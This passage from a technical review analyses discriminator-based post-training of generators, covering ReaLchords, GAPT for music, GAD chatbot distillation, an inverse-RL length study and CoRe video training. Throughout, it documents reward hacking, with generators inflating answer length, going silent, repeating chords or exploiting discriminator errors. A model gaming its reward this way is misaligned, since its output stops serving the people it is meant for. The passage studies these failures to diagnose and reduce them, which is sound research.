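Weakening the KL penalty therefore ruins the generator in the frozen case but improves it in the co-trained case. The same generator minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|p) + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|q)$, so an ideal co-trained discriminator acts as a second KL penalty, which keeps the generator close to the data. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a generator trained without an explicit KL penalty converges to the data distribution, provided both models have unlimited capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the generator's updates are small enough.

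The reward $-\log(1-D)$, which Wu and colleagues use in their 2025 music system, has about half as strong an effect on the generator once it is near the data. At $\beta = 0.25$, training would settle at roughly (0.54, 0.30, 0.16).

Some methods also replace the anchor with the latest generator in every round. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) does this with the language model's own log-probabilities serving as the discriminator, a procedure that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, analyse as a game between a generator and a learned reward. Each round then applies the frozen formula to the current generator:

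$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\left(\frac{p}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms shows that, apart from a constant, each round multiplies the gap $\log(\pi_t/p)$ by $1 - 1/\beta$. At $\beta = 2$ the gap halves every round, and at $\beta = 1$ it closes in one round. At $\beta = 0.5$ the generator swings back and forth for ever, and at $\beta = 0.25$ each swing is three times the size of the last. Retraining the discriminator doesn't prevent overshooting if the generator moves too far between updates. In practice, rounds usually end before the generator reaches the optimum, which has much the same effect as a larger $\beta$.

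### Adding a task reward

A task reward $t(y)$ adds a factor to each formula:

$$\text{frozen: } \pi^* \propto p^{1/\beta}\,q^{1-1/\beta}\,e^{t/\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{co-trained: } \pi \propto \big(p\,q^{\beta}\,e^{t}\big)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

Suppose 50% of songs in the data have ending A, and a flawed task reward gives 1 point to A and nothing to the other endings. At $\beta = 0.25$, A would rise to 99% of songs without a discriminator, 89% with a frozen one and 71% with a co-trained one. Removing the KL penalty with the co-trained discriminator would put A at 73%, because the optimum is then $p\,e^{t}$, the data distribution reweighted towards higher task reward.

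So even a perfect discriminator limits exploitation of a task reward but doesn't eliminate it. How much remains depends on the reward weights. Counting the realism reward five times, still with no KL penalty, would bring A down to 55%. It would also weaken the task reward's effect in cases where favouring A was justified.

### Several scales at once

If a developer sums the logits of $K$ identical discriminators, the reward is $K\log(p/q)$, and the optimum is the same as for a single discriminator with $\beta/K$ in place of $\beta$. With four copies of a perfect discriminator at $\beta = 1$, the optimum is (0.13, 0.14, 0.73), the same overshoot as with one copy at $\beta = 0.25$. Averaging the logits instead of summing them avoids this overshoot, because the reward stays at $\log(p/q)$.

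But averaging causes the opposite error when the scores come from separate parts of a sample. If a piece consists of four independent segments, its logit is the sum of the segments' logits, so their average is only a quarter of the correct reward. If each segment follows the toy example, its distribution moves only from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.58, 0.30, 0.12) at $\beta = 1$.

Real scales fall between these extremes because a short window and the whole song share only some of their evidence. In ReaLchords, for example, windows overlap by half, so a frame in the middle of a full-length song lies in two windows at each of the four smaller sizes, and in the song as a whole. If a developer added up all the window scores, the evidence from that frame could count nine times.

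In simple cases there is an exact correction. If each note depends only on the one before it, in the data and in the starting model, then for three notes

$$\log\frac{p(y_1,y_2,y_3)}{q(y_1,y_2,y_3)} = \log\frac{p(y_1,y_2)}{q(y_1,y_2)} + \log\frac{p(y_2,y_3)}{q(y_2,y_3)} - \log\frac{p(y_2)}{q(y_2)}$$

The two overlapping windows both count the middle note, so we have to subtract its score once. Songs have longer-range structure than these windows cover, and no fixed set of weights is right for all songs. Adding or removing a scale therefore changes the effective $\beta$ by an amount that is hard to predict, so $\beta$ needs tuning again.

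### What a local score can't detect

Suppose the data consists of the strings 00 and 11, equally often, and the generator produces all four two-bit strings equally often. Half of the generator's output, 01 and 10, never occurs in the data. But a discriminator that processes one bit at a time cannot distinguish the two sets, because 0s and 1s are equally common at each position in both. Its ideal output is 0.5 everywhere, so the generator gets no signal.

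Better training would not help. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are any scores for the two positions, then

$$\text{score}(00) + \text{score}(11) = s_1(0)+s_2(0)+s_1(1)+s_2(1) = \text{score}(01) + \text{score}(10)$$

so no choice of scores can rank both real strings above both false ones. A discriminator that sees both bits solves the problem at once, giving 2/3 to the real strings and 0 to the others. Similarly, four-beat windows can check every chord change in a song but not whether the verse ever comes back.

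Beltran-Velez and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the reward depends only on certain features of a sample, fine-tuning changes how often each combination of those features occurs, but does not change the relative proportions of samples that share the same features. In their experiments on one image generator, fine-tuning with a discriminator that used DINOv2 features cut the distance to real images, as measured with DINOv2, from 159 to 58. A discriminator that used features from InceptionV3, an older image classifier, cut it only to 151.

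Scores for text can also miss poor quality. de Masson d'Autume and colleagues built a model that picks each word based only on the previous four. Its samples were very poor, but it scored 20.67 on BLEU-5, which counts matching runs of up to five words, compared with 20.73 for the training data.

A local score that detects a difference can still mislead the generator if the score is frozen. In one example, strings have 20 independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.55 in the data and 0.5 in the starting model. The ideal score is $\log 1.1 \approx 0.095$ for each 1 and $\log 0.9 \approx -0.105$ for each 0. A typical real string has eleven 1s and a total score of 0.10. The string of twenty 1s has the highest score, 1.9, but occurs only about once in 156,000 real strings.

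A generator that maximises this reward without a KL penalty will produce only strings of all 1s. At $\beta = 1$ the penalty keeps each bit's probability of being 1 at the correct 55%, but at $\beta = 0.04$ about 88% of the strings are all 1s. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it. A slight preference for one chord could build up in the same way over a whole song.

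### Long and short outputs

When a discriminator scores every step and the generator decides when to stop, the sign of the reward can bias the length of the output. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) described this problem in imitation learning. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, so extra steps can only add to the total, which encourages the learner to keep going. The reward $\log D$ is never positive, which encourages it to stop early. With $D = 0.5$ at every step, a hundred-word text would score 69 under $-\log(1-D)$ and −69 under $\log D$, while a ten-word text would score 6.9 and −6.9.

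In their example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The ideal discriminator gives 0.5 to the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 to the step to the goal, and 0 to the step back, which the expert never takes. The corresponding rewards, calculated with natural logarithms, are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With later rewards discounted by 1% per step, the total is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour. The discriminator correctly gives the step back no reward, but the detour has a higher total because the learner collects the reward for the step from 1 to 2 twice.

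The bias can even be mistaken for learning. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. The robot reached about a third of the expert's reward, more than it did by copying demonstrations, because a constant positive reward is enough to teach it not to fall. On robot-arm tasks that call for speed, the same kind of reward failed completely, even with a trained discriminator and 600 human demonstrations.

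The logit can be positive or negative, but it has a similar problem early in training. The discriminator easily recognises the learner's steps at that stage, so most of the rewards are negative, and ending the episode is the quickest way to avoid them. Kostrikov and colleagues propose having the discriminator score the finished state as well, so that stopping gets a learned reward instead of an automatic zero. For text, the equivalent is scoring the end-of-sequence token. Wu and colleagues avoid per-step rewards by giving each finished chord track a single score.

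### When the discriminator is wrong

A real discriminator's logit is $\log(p/q)$ plus some error $\varepsilon(y)$. With a frozen discriminator, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto p(y)^{1/\beta}\,q(y)^{1-1/\beta}\,e^{\varepsilon(y)/\beta}$$

If a sample should score 0.5 but scores 0.95, its logit is too high by about 2.9. This makes the sample 19 times too likely relative to correctly scored ones at $\beta = 1$, and about 130,000 times too likely at $\beta = 0.25$. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, traces reward hacking to this effect, since the optimum can favour a worse sample when the reward ranks it above a better one.

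We can add a fourth ending to the toy example, a burst of noise that never occurs in the data and that the starting model produces once in a million songs. The noise was absent from the discriminator's training data, and the discriminator happens to score it 0.99. The noise would end about one song in 10,000 at $\beta = 1$ and 98% of songs at $\beta = 0.25$.

An ordinary accuracy test would almost certainly miss this error, because a test set of real songs and starting-model songs would hardly ever contain the noise. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives the exact cost of optimising a wrong reward $\hat r$ when the true one is $r$. Measured on the true objective, the loss is

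$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\hat r}\,\|\,\pi_r)$$

where $\pi_{\hat r}$ and $\pi_r$ are the optimal generators for the two rewards. This KL divergence is an average over samples from $\pi_{\hat r}$, the generator trained on the wrong reward. The errors that matter are therefore those on samples the generator will produce after fine-tuning, and before fine-tuning nobody has those samples to test on.

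Better optimisation doesn't guarantee that the generator will match the data. For features that the discriminator can detect, Beltran-Velez and colleagues bound the remaining difference between generator and data by the sum of two terms. The first is how far training stopped short of its optimum, and the second is how far that optimum is from the data. Longer training can shrink only the first.

The formulas describe the end point of training, which a real run may not reach. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce samples that the generator draws, and these might never include a one-in-a-million burst of noise. Gradual errors are more dangerous. If a slightly odd sample scores slightly higher and an odder one higher still, the generator can reach the extreme in small steps. A frozen discriminator never corrects such errors, and a co-trained one can do so only if it has the capacity to recognise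 the odd samples. How much damage the KL penalty can prevent in the meantime depends on how common very large errors are.

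## What happened when a music model was trained on such an ensemble?

Fine-tuning ReaLchords against its ensemble of frozen reward models made the chords fit the melody better but made them more monotonous. The 2025 live-music system added a co-trained discriminator, which restored much of the variety. Wu and colleagues call this method generative adversarial post-training (GAPT) and presented it at ICLR 2026.

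### Better harmony, less variety

Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the share of frames in which the chord contains the melody's current note. For rhythmic variety they computed the entropy of the chord lengths,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of chords that last $k$ frames. We can read $e^H$ as an effective number of chord lengths. A generator that used four lengths equally often would have an $e^H$ of exactly 4.

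| Model | Harmony | Chord-length entropy | Effective number of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 36.99% | 2.21 | 9.1 |
| Distilled model (KL penalty, no reward models) | 46.38% | 1.80 | 6.0 |
| ReaLchords | 48.17% | 1.35 | 3.9 |
| ReaLchords-M (multi-scale) | 54.29% | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Offline model (sees the whole melody) | 63.73% | 1.90 | 6.7 |
| Real songs in the test set | 70.94% | 2.19 | 8.9 |

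Most of the gain in harmony came from the KL penalty, which on its own added 9.4 points. The penalty keeps the generator close to the offline model, which is given the rest of the melody, so it trains the generator to anticipate the next notes. The full-length reward models added another 1.8 points and cut the effective number of chord lengths from six to about four. Wu and colleagues think the generator settled on "safer" progressions that satisfied both the reward models and the penalty. Their histograms show that it tended to hold chords for two or four beats.

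Ten musicians who compared pairs of eight-second clips still rated all the fine-tuned models above the one with only likelihood training, and both versions of ReaLchords above the distilled model. But eight seconds is too short for a listener to notice that a generator plays much the same thing under every melody.

The multi-scale version did better on both harmony and entropy, but the extra scales may not have restored variety. Wu and colleagues also gave this version heavier penalties for silence and long-held chords, with a weight of 10 instead of 2, and entropy varied so much between training runs that the 95% intervals overlap (1.35 ± 0.30 and 1.66 ± 0.20). The improvement in harmony is well outside the intervals, but the musicians' preference for the multi-scale version was not statistically significant.

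Variety also fell when Wu and colleagues combined two full-length reward models, whichever kinds they used. Entropy was 1.80 with one contrastive model and 1.70 with one discriminative model. It was 1.55 with two contrastive models, 1.63 with two discriminative models, and 1.56 with one of each. This fits the formula for summed scores, in which adding a second model has much the same effect as halving $\beta$, but the support is weak because the interval for the single contrastive model is wide (± 0.29).

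### Silence, held chords and early stopping

ReaLchords also needed three hand-written penalties, each of one point per token before weighting. The first applied to chords held for longer than eight beats. The second applied to silent tokens if the chords were silent in more than 4% of the frames where the melody was sounding, 4% being the rate in the training data. It exempted the first two beats. The third applied to every token missing because the generator ended the chord track before the melody finished.

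When Wu and colleagues removed all three, the share of silent frames rose from 4.90% to 27.85%, compared with 2.83% in real songs. Measured harmony fell only from 48.17% to 46.92%, because the measure excludes frames in which the chords are silent. A generator can therefore stay silent whenever the next note is hard to predict, with little effect on its harmony score.

Without the penalties, the distilled model, which had no reward models to exploit, was silent in 32.67% of frames, so the reward models were not the only cause of the silence. The anchor is probably responsible. The offline model is given the next notes and assigns very low probability to a chord that clashes with them, so a wrong guess scores badly and silence is safer. Even with the penalties, ReaLchords often stayed silent for the first few beats. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between the silence penalty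 and the low reward for bad guesses, and note that human improvisers also wait when they play with a stranger.

The evidence for the other two penalties is weaker. Without the penalty for held chords, 0.78% of chords were too long, close to the 0.71% in real songs. The penalty cut the figure to 0.02%, so it removed some normal musical behaviour. The pretrained model ended too soon in 21.66% of cases, but ReaLchords never did, with or without the penalty for early stopping. Wu and colleagues write that removing this penalty leads to many early stops, but their figures don't show this.

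Repetition is an old problem in this field. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) fine-tuned a melody generator on hand-written rules from music theory, including one against repeating a note too often. In *RL-Duet* (2020), Jiang, Jin and colleagues objected that such lists are never complete and that the rules can conflict, since some punish flat melodies while others encourage repetition. They replaced most of the rules with four networks trained by likelihood, each of which predicted notes from a different part of the musical context. The reward for a note was its probability under these networks. They expected the four to disagree about "fooling instances", dull or unpleasant passages that a single network overrates, but they still kept a hand-written penalty for repeating a pitch many times.

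Wu and colleagues tried likelihood models as the reward for ReaLchords, along with all of their own penalties, and the generator learned to repeat a single chord. This kind of reward is highest for the most predictable output, and in most frames of a real song the safest prediction is that the chord stays the same. As with the string of twenty 1s, the highest-scoring sequence is very different from a typical one. The penalty for held chords may also have been avoidable, because it was based on how long a chord lasted and a generator could strike the same chord again. GAPT instead penalises more than four repeats in a row.

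This failure doesn't prove that the approach of Jiang and colleagues was wrong in its original setting. They trained on roughly 400 Bach chorales, and their generator started each piece with a few real notes, whereas ReaLchords had to start without any.

### Complaints from musicians

In *ReaLJam* (Scarlatos, Roberts and colleagues, 2025), six experienced musicians played live with these models. They compared other settings with a baseline session that used the full-length version of ReaLchords, and each answer counted as +1, 0 or −1. The model with only likelihood training averaged −0.58, because it would play sensibly for a while and then produce erratic chords or long silences. The multi-scale version averaged +0.29. When the musicians chose their own settings for a final session, three picked the multi-scale version and none picked the likelihood-trained one.

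The musicians rated their enjoyment 4.3 out of 5, but they rated both how well the chords adapted to them and their sense of control at only 2.7. Two said the chords sometimes felt "random". Others felt the chords lacked song structure, such as a four-bar pattern or a resolution in bar eight. Scarlatos and colleagues suggested adding rewards for structure or diversity.

The reward models in ReaLchords could not have provided this, because training on mismatched pairs gave them no information about whether a chord sequence makes sense by itself.

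### A discriminator for the chords alone

Wu and colleagues attributed the monotony of ReaLchords to reward hacking. A few simple chords fit many melodies, and reward models that score one accompaniment at a time can't detect the repetition. The generator still exploited the reward models in the GAPT experiments, even though they were better classifiers than the earlier ones. The full-length discriminative model had an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.79 before, though on a different mix of songs.

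GAPT's chord-only discriminator also scores one track at a time, but it trains on the generator's own tracks, so it can learn which tracks the generator overuses. Suppose one chord loop makes up half of the generated tracks and 1% of the real ones. An ideal discriminator gives it a probability of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5), or about 0.02, of being real. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is then about 0.02, compared with 0.69 for a track that is equally common in both. Without the melody, the discriminator can't judge whether the chords fit it, so the generator could earn a high reward with the chords of an unrelated song. The frozen reward models would give those chords a low score.

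The total reward is an equally weighted sum of the score for fit, the rule penalties and the realism reward. Wu and colleagues also added a small entropy bonus, which rewards the generator for spreading its probability over more chords.

The researchers were concerned that a discriminator that learned too fast would leave the generator with no useful signal, so they updated it on a two-phase schedule. In the first 200 steps, the discriminator got one update for every five of the generator's. After that, it got an update only if the realism reward, averaged over the last three generator updates, was above 1.0. If every track got the same score, that threshold would correspond to a $D$ of about 0.63. A discriminator that can do no better than chance gives a reward of 0.69, which is below the threshold, so the discriminator stayed fixed until it scored the generator's tracks above chance level.

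The discriminator received 40 updates in the first phase and only 27 in the remaining 800 steps. For most of the run, the generator was training against a frozen discriminator that was occasionally replaced. The formula for a co-trained discriminator assumes that it always keeps up with the generator, so the formula applies only loosely here.

### How much variety came back

Wu and colleagues tested the models on held-out songs from the three training collections and on Wikifonia, a collection the chord models had not been trained on. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct chord sequences, and computed it using an encoder from one of the reward models.

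| Model | Harmony, test set | Diversity, test set | Harmony, Wikifonia | Diversity, Wikifonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 0.368 | 29.49 | 0.362 | 16.40 |
| ReaLchords (reproduction) | 0.484 | 20.97 | 0.475 | 8.42 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.81 | 0.447 | 8.03 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.65 | 0.470 | 11.30 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.92 | 0.784 | 10.96 |

The two GAPT rows differ only in the discriminator. Adding it closed about four fifths of the gap in diversity between the generator and real songs on the test set, with no loss of harmony. The reproduction of ReaLchords is a less exact control, because it had no entropy bonus and was trained on only one of the three collections. But GAPT without the discriminator had the entropy bonus and all three collections, and it was no more diverse than the reproduction, so neither explains the improvement.

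The likelihood-trained model scored higher than real songs on diversity but had by far the worst harmony, so more diversity is not always better. Harmony remains far from that of real songs in every version, partly because the generator has no access to the next note.

Over three training runs, GAPT averaged 25.54 ± 1.48 for diversity and 0.497 ± 0.017 for harmony. Its gain in diversity over the version without the discriminator is about three times the spread across runs, but its gain in harmony, 0.021, is hardly larger than the spread and could be due to chance. The diversity gain doesn't depend on PPO. When Wu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, the discriminator raised diversity from 16.87 to 26.60.

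The average number of different notes per chord, which is measured without the reward model's encoder, shows the same pattern. It is 3.28 in the real test songs. The generator trained without the discriminator averaged 3.00, which suggests that it had reduced its vocabulary almost entirely to plain three-note chords. GAPT averaged 3.18. Wu and colleagues collected these numbers to check whether the models were exploiting the reward in a different way. A chord with more notes is more likely to contain the melody note, so a generator could raise its harmony score by using very dense chords. None of the models did this.

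### Playing with a partner

The melody was fixed in these tests, but Wu and colleagues also trained a melody generator that reacts to the chords and had it play with each chord model. The discriminator made more difference here than with fixed melodies. Without it, diversity was 5.66 and harmony 0.540, compared with 12.91 and 0.648 for GAPT. The likelihood-trained model scored highest on both, with 18.07 and 0.650. Wu and colleagues explain that the melody generator was trained to accommodate the chords, so the chord model doesn't have to recover from its own mistakes.

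Twelve experienced musicians also played with the likelihood-trained model, the ReaLchords reproduction and GAPT, without knowing which was which. They played a set melody with each model, improvised with a change of key halfway through, and improvised freely while watching the upcoming chords. They then rated how quickly the model adapted, how well its chords matched the melody, and how much control they felt they had. GAPT had the highest average rating on all three questions, but its lead over ReaLchords was significant only for adaptation and control. The recordings showed a similar pattern: harmony was almost the same for the two models (0.467 and 0.462), while GAPT's diversity was higher (11.79 against 9.79). One musician said ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

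The likelihood-trained model again had the highest diversity (12.47) and the lowest harmony (0.448). No musician played with the version of GAPT that lacked the discriminator, so the study alone can't separate the discriminator's effect from the effects of the extra training songs and the entropy bonus. The test-set results make the discriminator the most likely explanation.

### What the discriminator couldn't replace

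GAPT still depends on four hand-written rules against silence, early stopping, repeated chords and invalid output, such as continuing a chord that never started. When Wu and colleagues removed the rules, the generator produced invalid sequences despite the discriminator. A discriminator should reject these easily, because real tracks never contain them, but $-\log(1-D)$ gives little guidance when every sample looks fake.

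Doubling the weight of the realism reward lowered harmony to 0.456, which is worse than without any discriminator. This is expected of a discriminator that can't detect whether the chords fit, because a heavier realism reward makes the score for fit count for less.

When the discriminator was also given the melody, diversity fell from 26.65 to 23.55 and harmony from 0.497 to 0.467. Wu and colleagues suspect that this discriminator memorised particular pairs of melody and chords from the training set. Another possible reason is that it could recognise generated tracks by their wrong notes, which the generator can't entirely avoid because it has no access to what comes next. The discriminator could then have told real and generated tracks apart without learning as much about variety.

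These experiments provide no evidence about discriminators at several scales, since every model in GAPT's reward covers the full length.

### Was the KL penalty too weak?

Wu and colleagues write that a KL penalty is insufficient to prevent reward hacking in this setting, but they don't report a test of different KL weights. GAPT and its version without the discriminator both use a weight of 0.001, which is very light. If fine-tuning made a chord track $e^{100}$ times as likely as it was under the anchor, the penalty for playing it would be 0.1, while raising $D$ from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 1.6 to the reward. At this weight, the penalty did not even keep the sequences valid once the rules were removed, although Wu and colleagues had relied on a KL penalty for that purpose in the 2024 experiments.

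ReaLchords used a weight of 0.5 but multiplied the reward by 50, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.01 per point of the original score. That is about ten times the weight in GAPT, though the comparison is rough because GAPT normalises its scores. Rhythmic variety still fell, but this result also comes from a single weight.

The 2024 results do not clearly show that fine-tuning fails when the anchor is the pretrained model, though the GAPT paper cites the 2024 work for that claim. With that anchor, fine-tuning with one contrastive and one discriminative model reached 46.12% harmony and an entropy of 1.56. ReaLchords, with the offline model as the anchor, reached 48.17% and 1.35. The pretrained anchor therefore gave slightly worse harmony and, if anything, more rhythmic variety.

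The distilled model gives an idea of what a much heavier KL penalty would do, because the reward models have no influence on it. Its entropy was 1.80, compared with 1.35 for ReaLchords, and its harmony was only 1.8 points lower, though the musicians in the listening test liked it less. Wu and colleagues report no run with a heavier penalty for GAPT, so it is unknown how much variety such a penalty could have preserved without a discriminator, or how much it would have reduced harmony.

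## Does retraining the discriminator stop the exploitation?

Wu and colleagues compared GAPT's co-trained discriminator with no discriminator, so their results can't show how much of the recovered variety came from retraining. A frozen chord-only discriminator might have done as well. Researchers working on chatbots, video and code have compared frozen and retrained discriminators directly. Retraining usually stopped the exploit that spoiled the frozen run, but the two versions often differed in other ways too. In the video experiments, retraining alone ended in collapse.

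### Imitating a chatbot from its answers

In November 2025, Ye and colleagues published a method called generative adversarial distillation (GAD). Distillation means training a small model, the student, to behave like a larger one, the teacher. Their teacher, GPT-5-Chat, gave one answer to each of about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and was not used again in training. The students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

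For each prompt, the student writes eight answers. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output layer, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into a score for the whole answer. GRPO updates the student on these scores. The discriminator then gets an update on the same answers, each paired with the teacher's answer to that prompt, and minimises the Bradley–Terry loss

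$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(y_{\text{student}})\big)$$

This loss is 0.13 if the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher than the student's, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The discriminator therefore keeps learning whatever differences remain between the current student's answers and the teacher's.

The student and the discriminator both begin with a warm-up epoch, which is one pass through the data. During warm-up, the student learns to imitate the teacher's answers by likelihood training, and the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Two adversarial epochs follow. At 256 prompts per step, the three epochs take about 2,400 steps.

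To test a frozen discriminator, Ye and colleagues gave the student the same kind of warm-up, then held it fixed while they trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs. They then froze the discriminator and started reinforcement learning. After about 300 steps the student's answers were far too long, at up to 1,300 tokens each, while the teacher's answers to test prompts from the same collection averaged 329. Ye and colleagues report that the co-trained version stayed stable for thousands of steps.

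However, the two discriminators were trained differently. The frozen one was trained for two epochs on answers from one fixed student, which may have made it rely more on accidental cues. The paper also doesn't state which student it used for this comparison.

Co-training didn't entirely stop the drift in length. The 14-billion-parameter student averaged 322 tokens on the test prompts before distillation and 439 afterwards, well above the teacher's average. In theory, an ideal co-trained discriminator would leave the student between its starting point and the teacher's average. All five students wrote longer answers than the teacher on all four test sets. Ye and colleagues also chose each model's final checkpoint from those with an acceptable answer length, so any checkpoint with much longer answers would not appear in the results.

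The answers did get better. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave the largest student 52.1, compared with 50.6 for the same model trained only by imitation and 51.7 for the teacher. Human annotators compared the GAD student with the original model and the imitation-trained one, but not with the student that had the frozen discriminator. In almost all of these comparisons, they preferred the GAD student more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

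The benefit also depended on a balance between the student and the discriminator. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 it reached by imitation alone. Pairing a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

Ma and colleagues later trained two student families with GAD, using three random seeds for each. In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers averaged 89% but fell below chance six times. When half of each training batch came from a store of recent comparisons, it fell below chance only once. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) also reports that, throughout GAD training, the discriminator gave some groups of answers such similar scores that GRPO may have been magnifying noise.

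### A discriminator that learned to prefer length

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) used a discriminator simple enough to inspect. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. Here the examples were 4,000 answers written by GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children, and the generator was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

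The discriminator's input is not the answer's text but eight numbers describing it: another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the shares of five topics, and the length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and pairwise products, with a separate version for each audience. The reward is $\log D$. In the main comparison, Wiliński and colleagues first trained the generator to imitate the expert answers by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then ran 1,250 steps of GRPO with a KL weight of 0.01.

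With the discriminator frozen, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The adult discriminator's weights explain why. Its logit contains the terms $2.57\,\ell + 2.75\,\ell^2$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length in tokens divided by 2,048. This increase in length adds about 2.4 to the logit, ignoring interactions between length and the other features, which multiplies the odds of "expert" by roughly ten.

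The expert answers averaged only 532 tokens, so the generator's answers were not too short to begin with. After SFT, they were hard to distinguish from the experts' answers on these features. A discriminator fitted to such similar groups has little real difference to learn, and its preference for length may have been largely due to chance in the sample. In a separate check, the scores of a discriminator that used only length and topics correlated with length at 0.94 for adults and 0.92 for children.

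Wiliński and colleagues tracked the failure with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a random expert answer outscores a random generator answer, with ties counting as half. At 1 the expert answer always scores higher, and 0.5 is chance. By the end of the run with the frozen discriminator, AUC was 0.094 for adults and 0.057 for children, so the generator's answer outscored the expert's more than nine times in ten.

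An AUC this low can occur even if the discriminator was right about its training data. In the toy example of songs with three possible endings, an over-optimised generator ends almost every song with C, the ending that an ideal frozen discriminator scores highest. The 20% of real songs that end in C can tie with the generator's songs, but the rest score lower, so the AUC is 0.10. A low AUC shows that the generator has moved past the data in the direction the reward favours, whether or not the scores were accurate at the start.

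In the refitted version, the discriminator was fitted again on every batch after the first five steps, with half of the weight on the original samples and half on a buffer covering the last 30 steps. The table shows the results for both starting models. The length distance is the Wasserstein distance between the generator's lengths and the experts', which measures how far the lengths would have to shift, on average, to match.

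| Starting model | Discriminator | Length distance in tokens (adult / child) | AUC (adult / child) | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | Frozen | 948 / 987 | 0.094 / 0.057 | 58.1% |
| After SFT | Refitted | 174 / 133 | 0.546 / 0.533 | 85.8% |
| Original model | Frozen | 92 / 53 | 0.567 / 0.657 | 67.0% |
| Original model | Refitted | 102 / 39 | 0.647 / 0.722 | 72.1% |

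With another language model as the judge, SFT alone won 79.0% of its comparisons with the original model, so further training against the frozen discriminator undid much of the gain from SFT, while training against the refitted one added to it. In direct comparisons between the two generators that started from SFT, the one trained against the refitted discriminator won 84.2% of the time, not counting ties.

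Refitting the discriminator made much less difference when training started from the original model, where the frozen run showed no comparable growth in length. It also made little difference once Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, with the frozen version winning 83.7% after SFT and the refitted version 84.6%. Removing the one feature that the generator exploited therefore worked about as well as refitting, but it requires knowing which feature to remove.

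Even with refitting, the SFT-started generator moved away from the expert answers. Its distance from them, measured jointly over all eight features, rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 during training, although AUC stayed near chance. The discriminator can only detect differences in the averages of the features, their squares and their products, so it can miss other changes. Wiliński and colleagues write that their result concerns the failure they observed and doesn't guarantee against every form of reward hacking, and that their intervals don't include variation between training runs.

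### Separating retraining from other changes in video

The experiments in *CoRe* used Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a text-to-video model. The reward model in *CoRe* is a small network that takes the generator's internal features as input. It scores partly denoised videos in the generator's compressed representation, so they don't have to be decoded into pixels first. Because this representation is continuous, the generator can be trained by backpropagating the score's gradient through the last denoising step, without policy-gradient reinforcement learning.

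The fixed reward model was trained on pairs of better and worse videos, like a preference model, and then frozen. With no other restraint, the generator's videos blurred by step 15 and collapsed by step 100. Adding a data loss, which continues the generator's ordinary pretraining on real videos, slowed the damage. Over 1,000 steps, the average score of generated videos still rose from 0.67 to 0.78, while that of real videos stayed near 0.55. The share of generated videos with clear motion fell from 68% to 28%. The damage took a different form in another fixed-reward run, where motion hardly changed in 500 steps but image quality fell from 67.9 to 60.0.

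*CoRe* retrains the reward model on new generated videos 10 times for every generator update in the main algorithm, and 5 to 10 times in practice. It also changes what the generator is trained to do. Leaving out constants, the generator minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; \ell_{\text{real}} - \ell_{\text{gen}}\big) + \lambda_k\Big(1 - e^{-\|z_{\text{gen}} - z_{\text{real}}\|^2/2\sigma^2}\Big) + \lambda_{\text{data}}\, L_{\text{data}}$$

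where $\ell$ is the reward model's logit and $z$ is the feature vector from which it computes that logit. The first term sets a relative target: a generated video only has to score as high as a real video for the same prompt. The second term, the kernel anchor, pulls the features of the two videos together. The third is the data loss.

Under *CoRe*, the gap between the scores of real and generated videos stays near zero, but this is partly by design. The first term stops influencing the generator once the scores are equal, which happened on 44% of the generator's steps. The retrained reward model also separated real from generated videos only weakly, scoring both at about 0.55. A small gap alone therefore doesn't show that the videos are good.

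The ablations show the effect of retraining more clearly. The runs in the "absolute target" rows below use a retrained reward model but push every generated video towards a fixed high score, with no kernel anchor. The runs in the last four rows start from the same checkpoint and differ only in the generator's objective. The overall score averages six measures from VBench, a video benchmark.

| Setting | Motion | Image quality | Overall |
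|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained generator | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Fixed reward, step 500 | 67.1 | 60.0 | 80.6 |
| Retrained, absolute target, step 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| Same run, step 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
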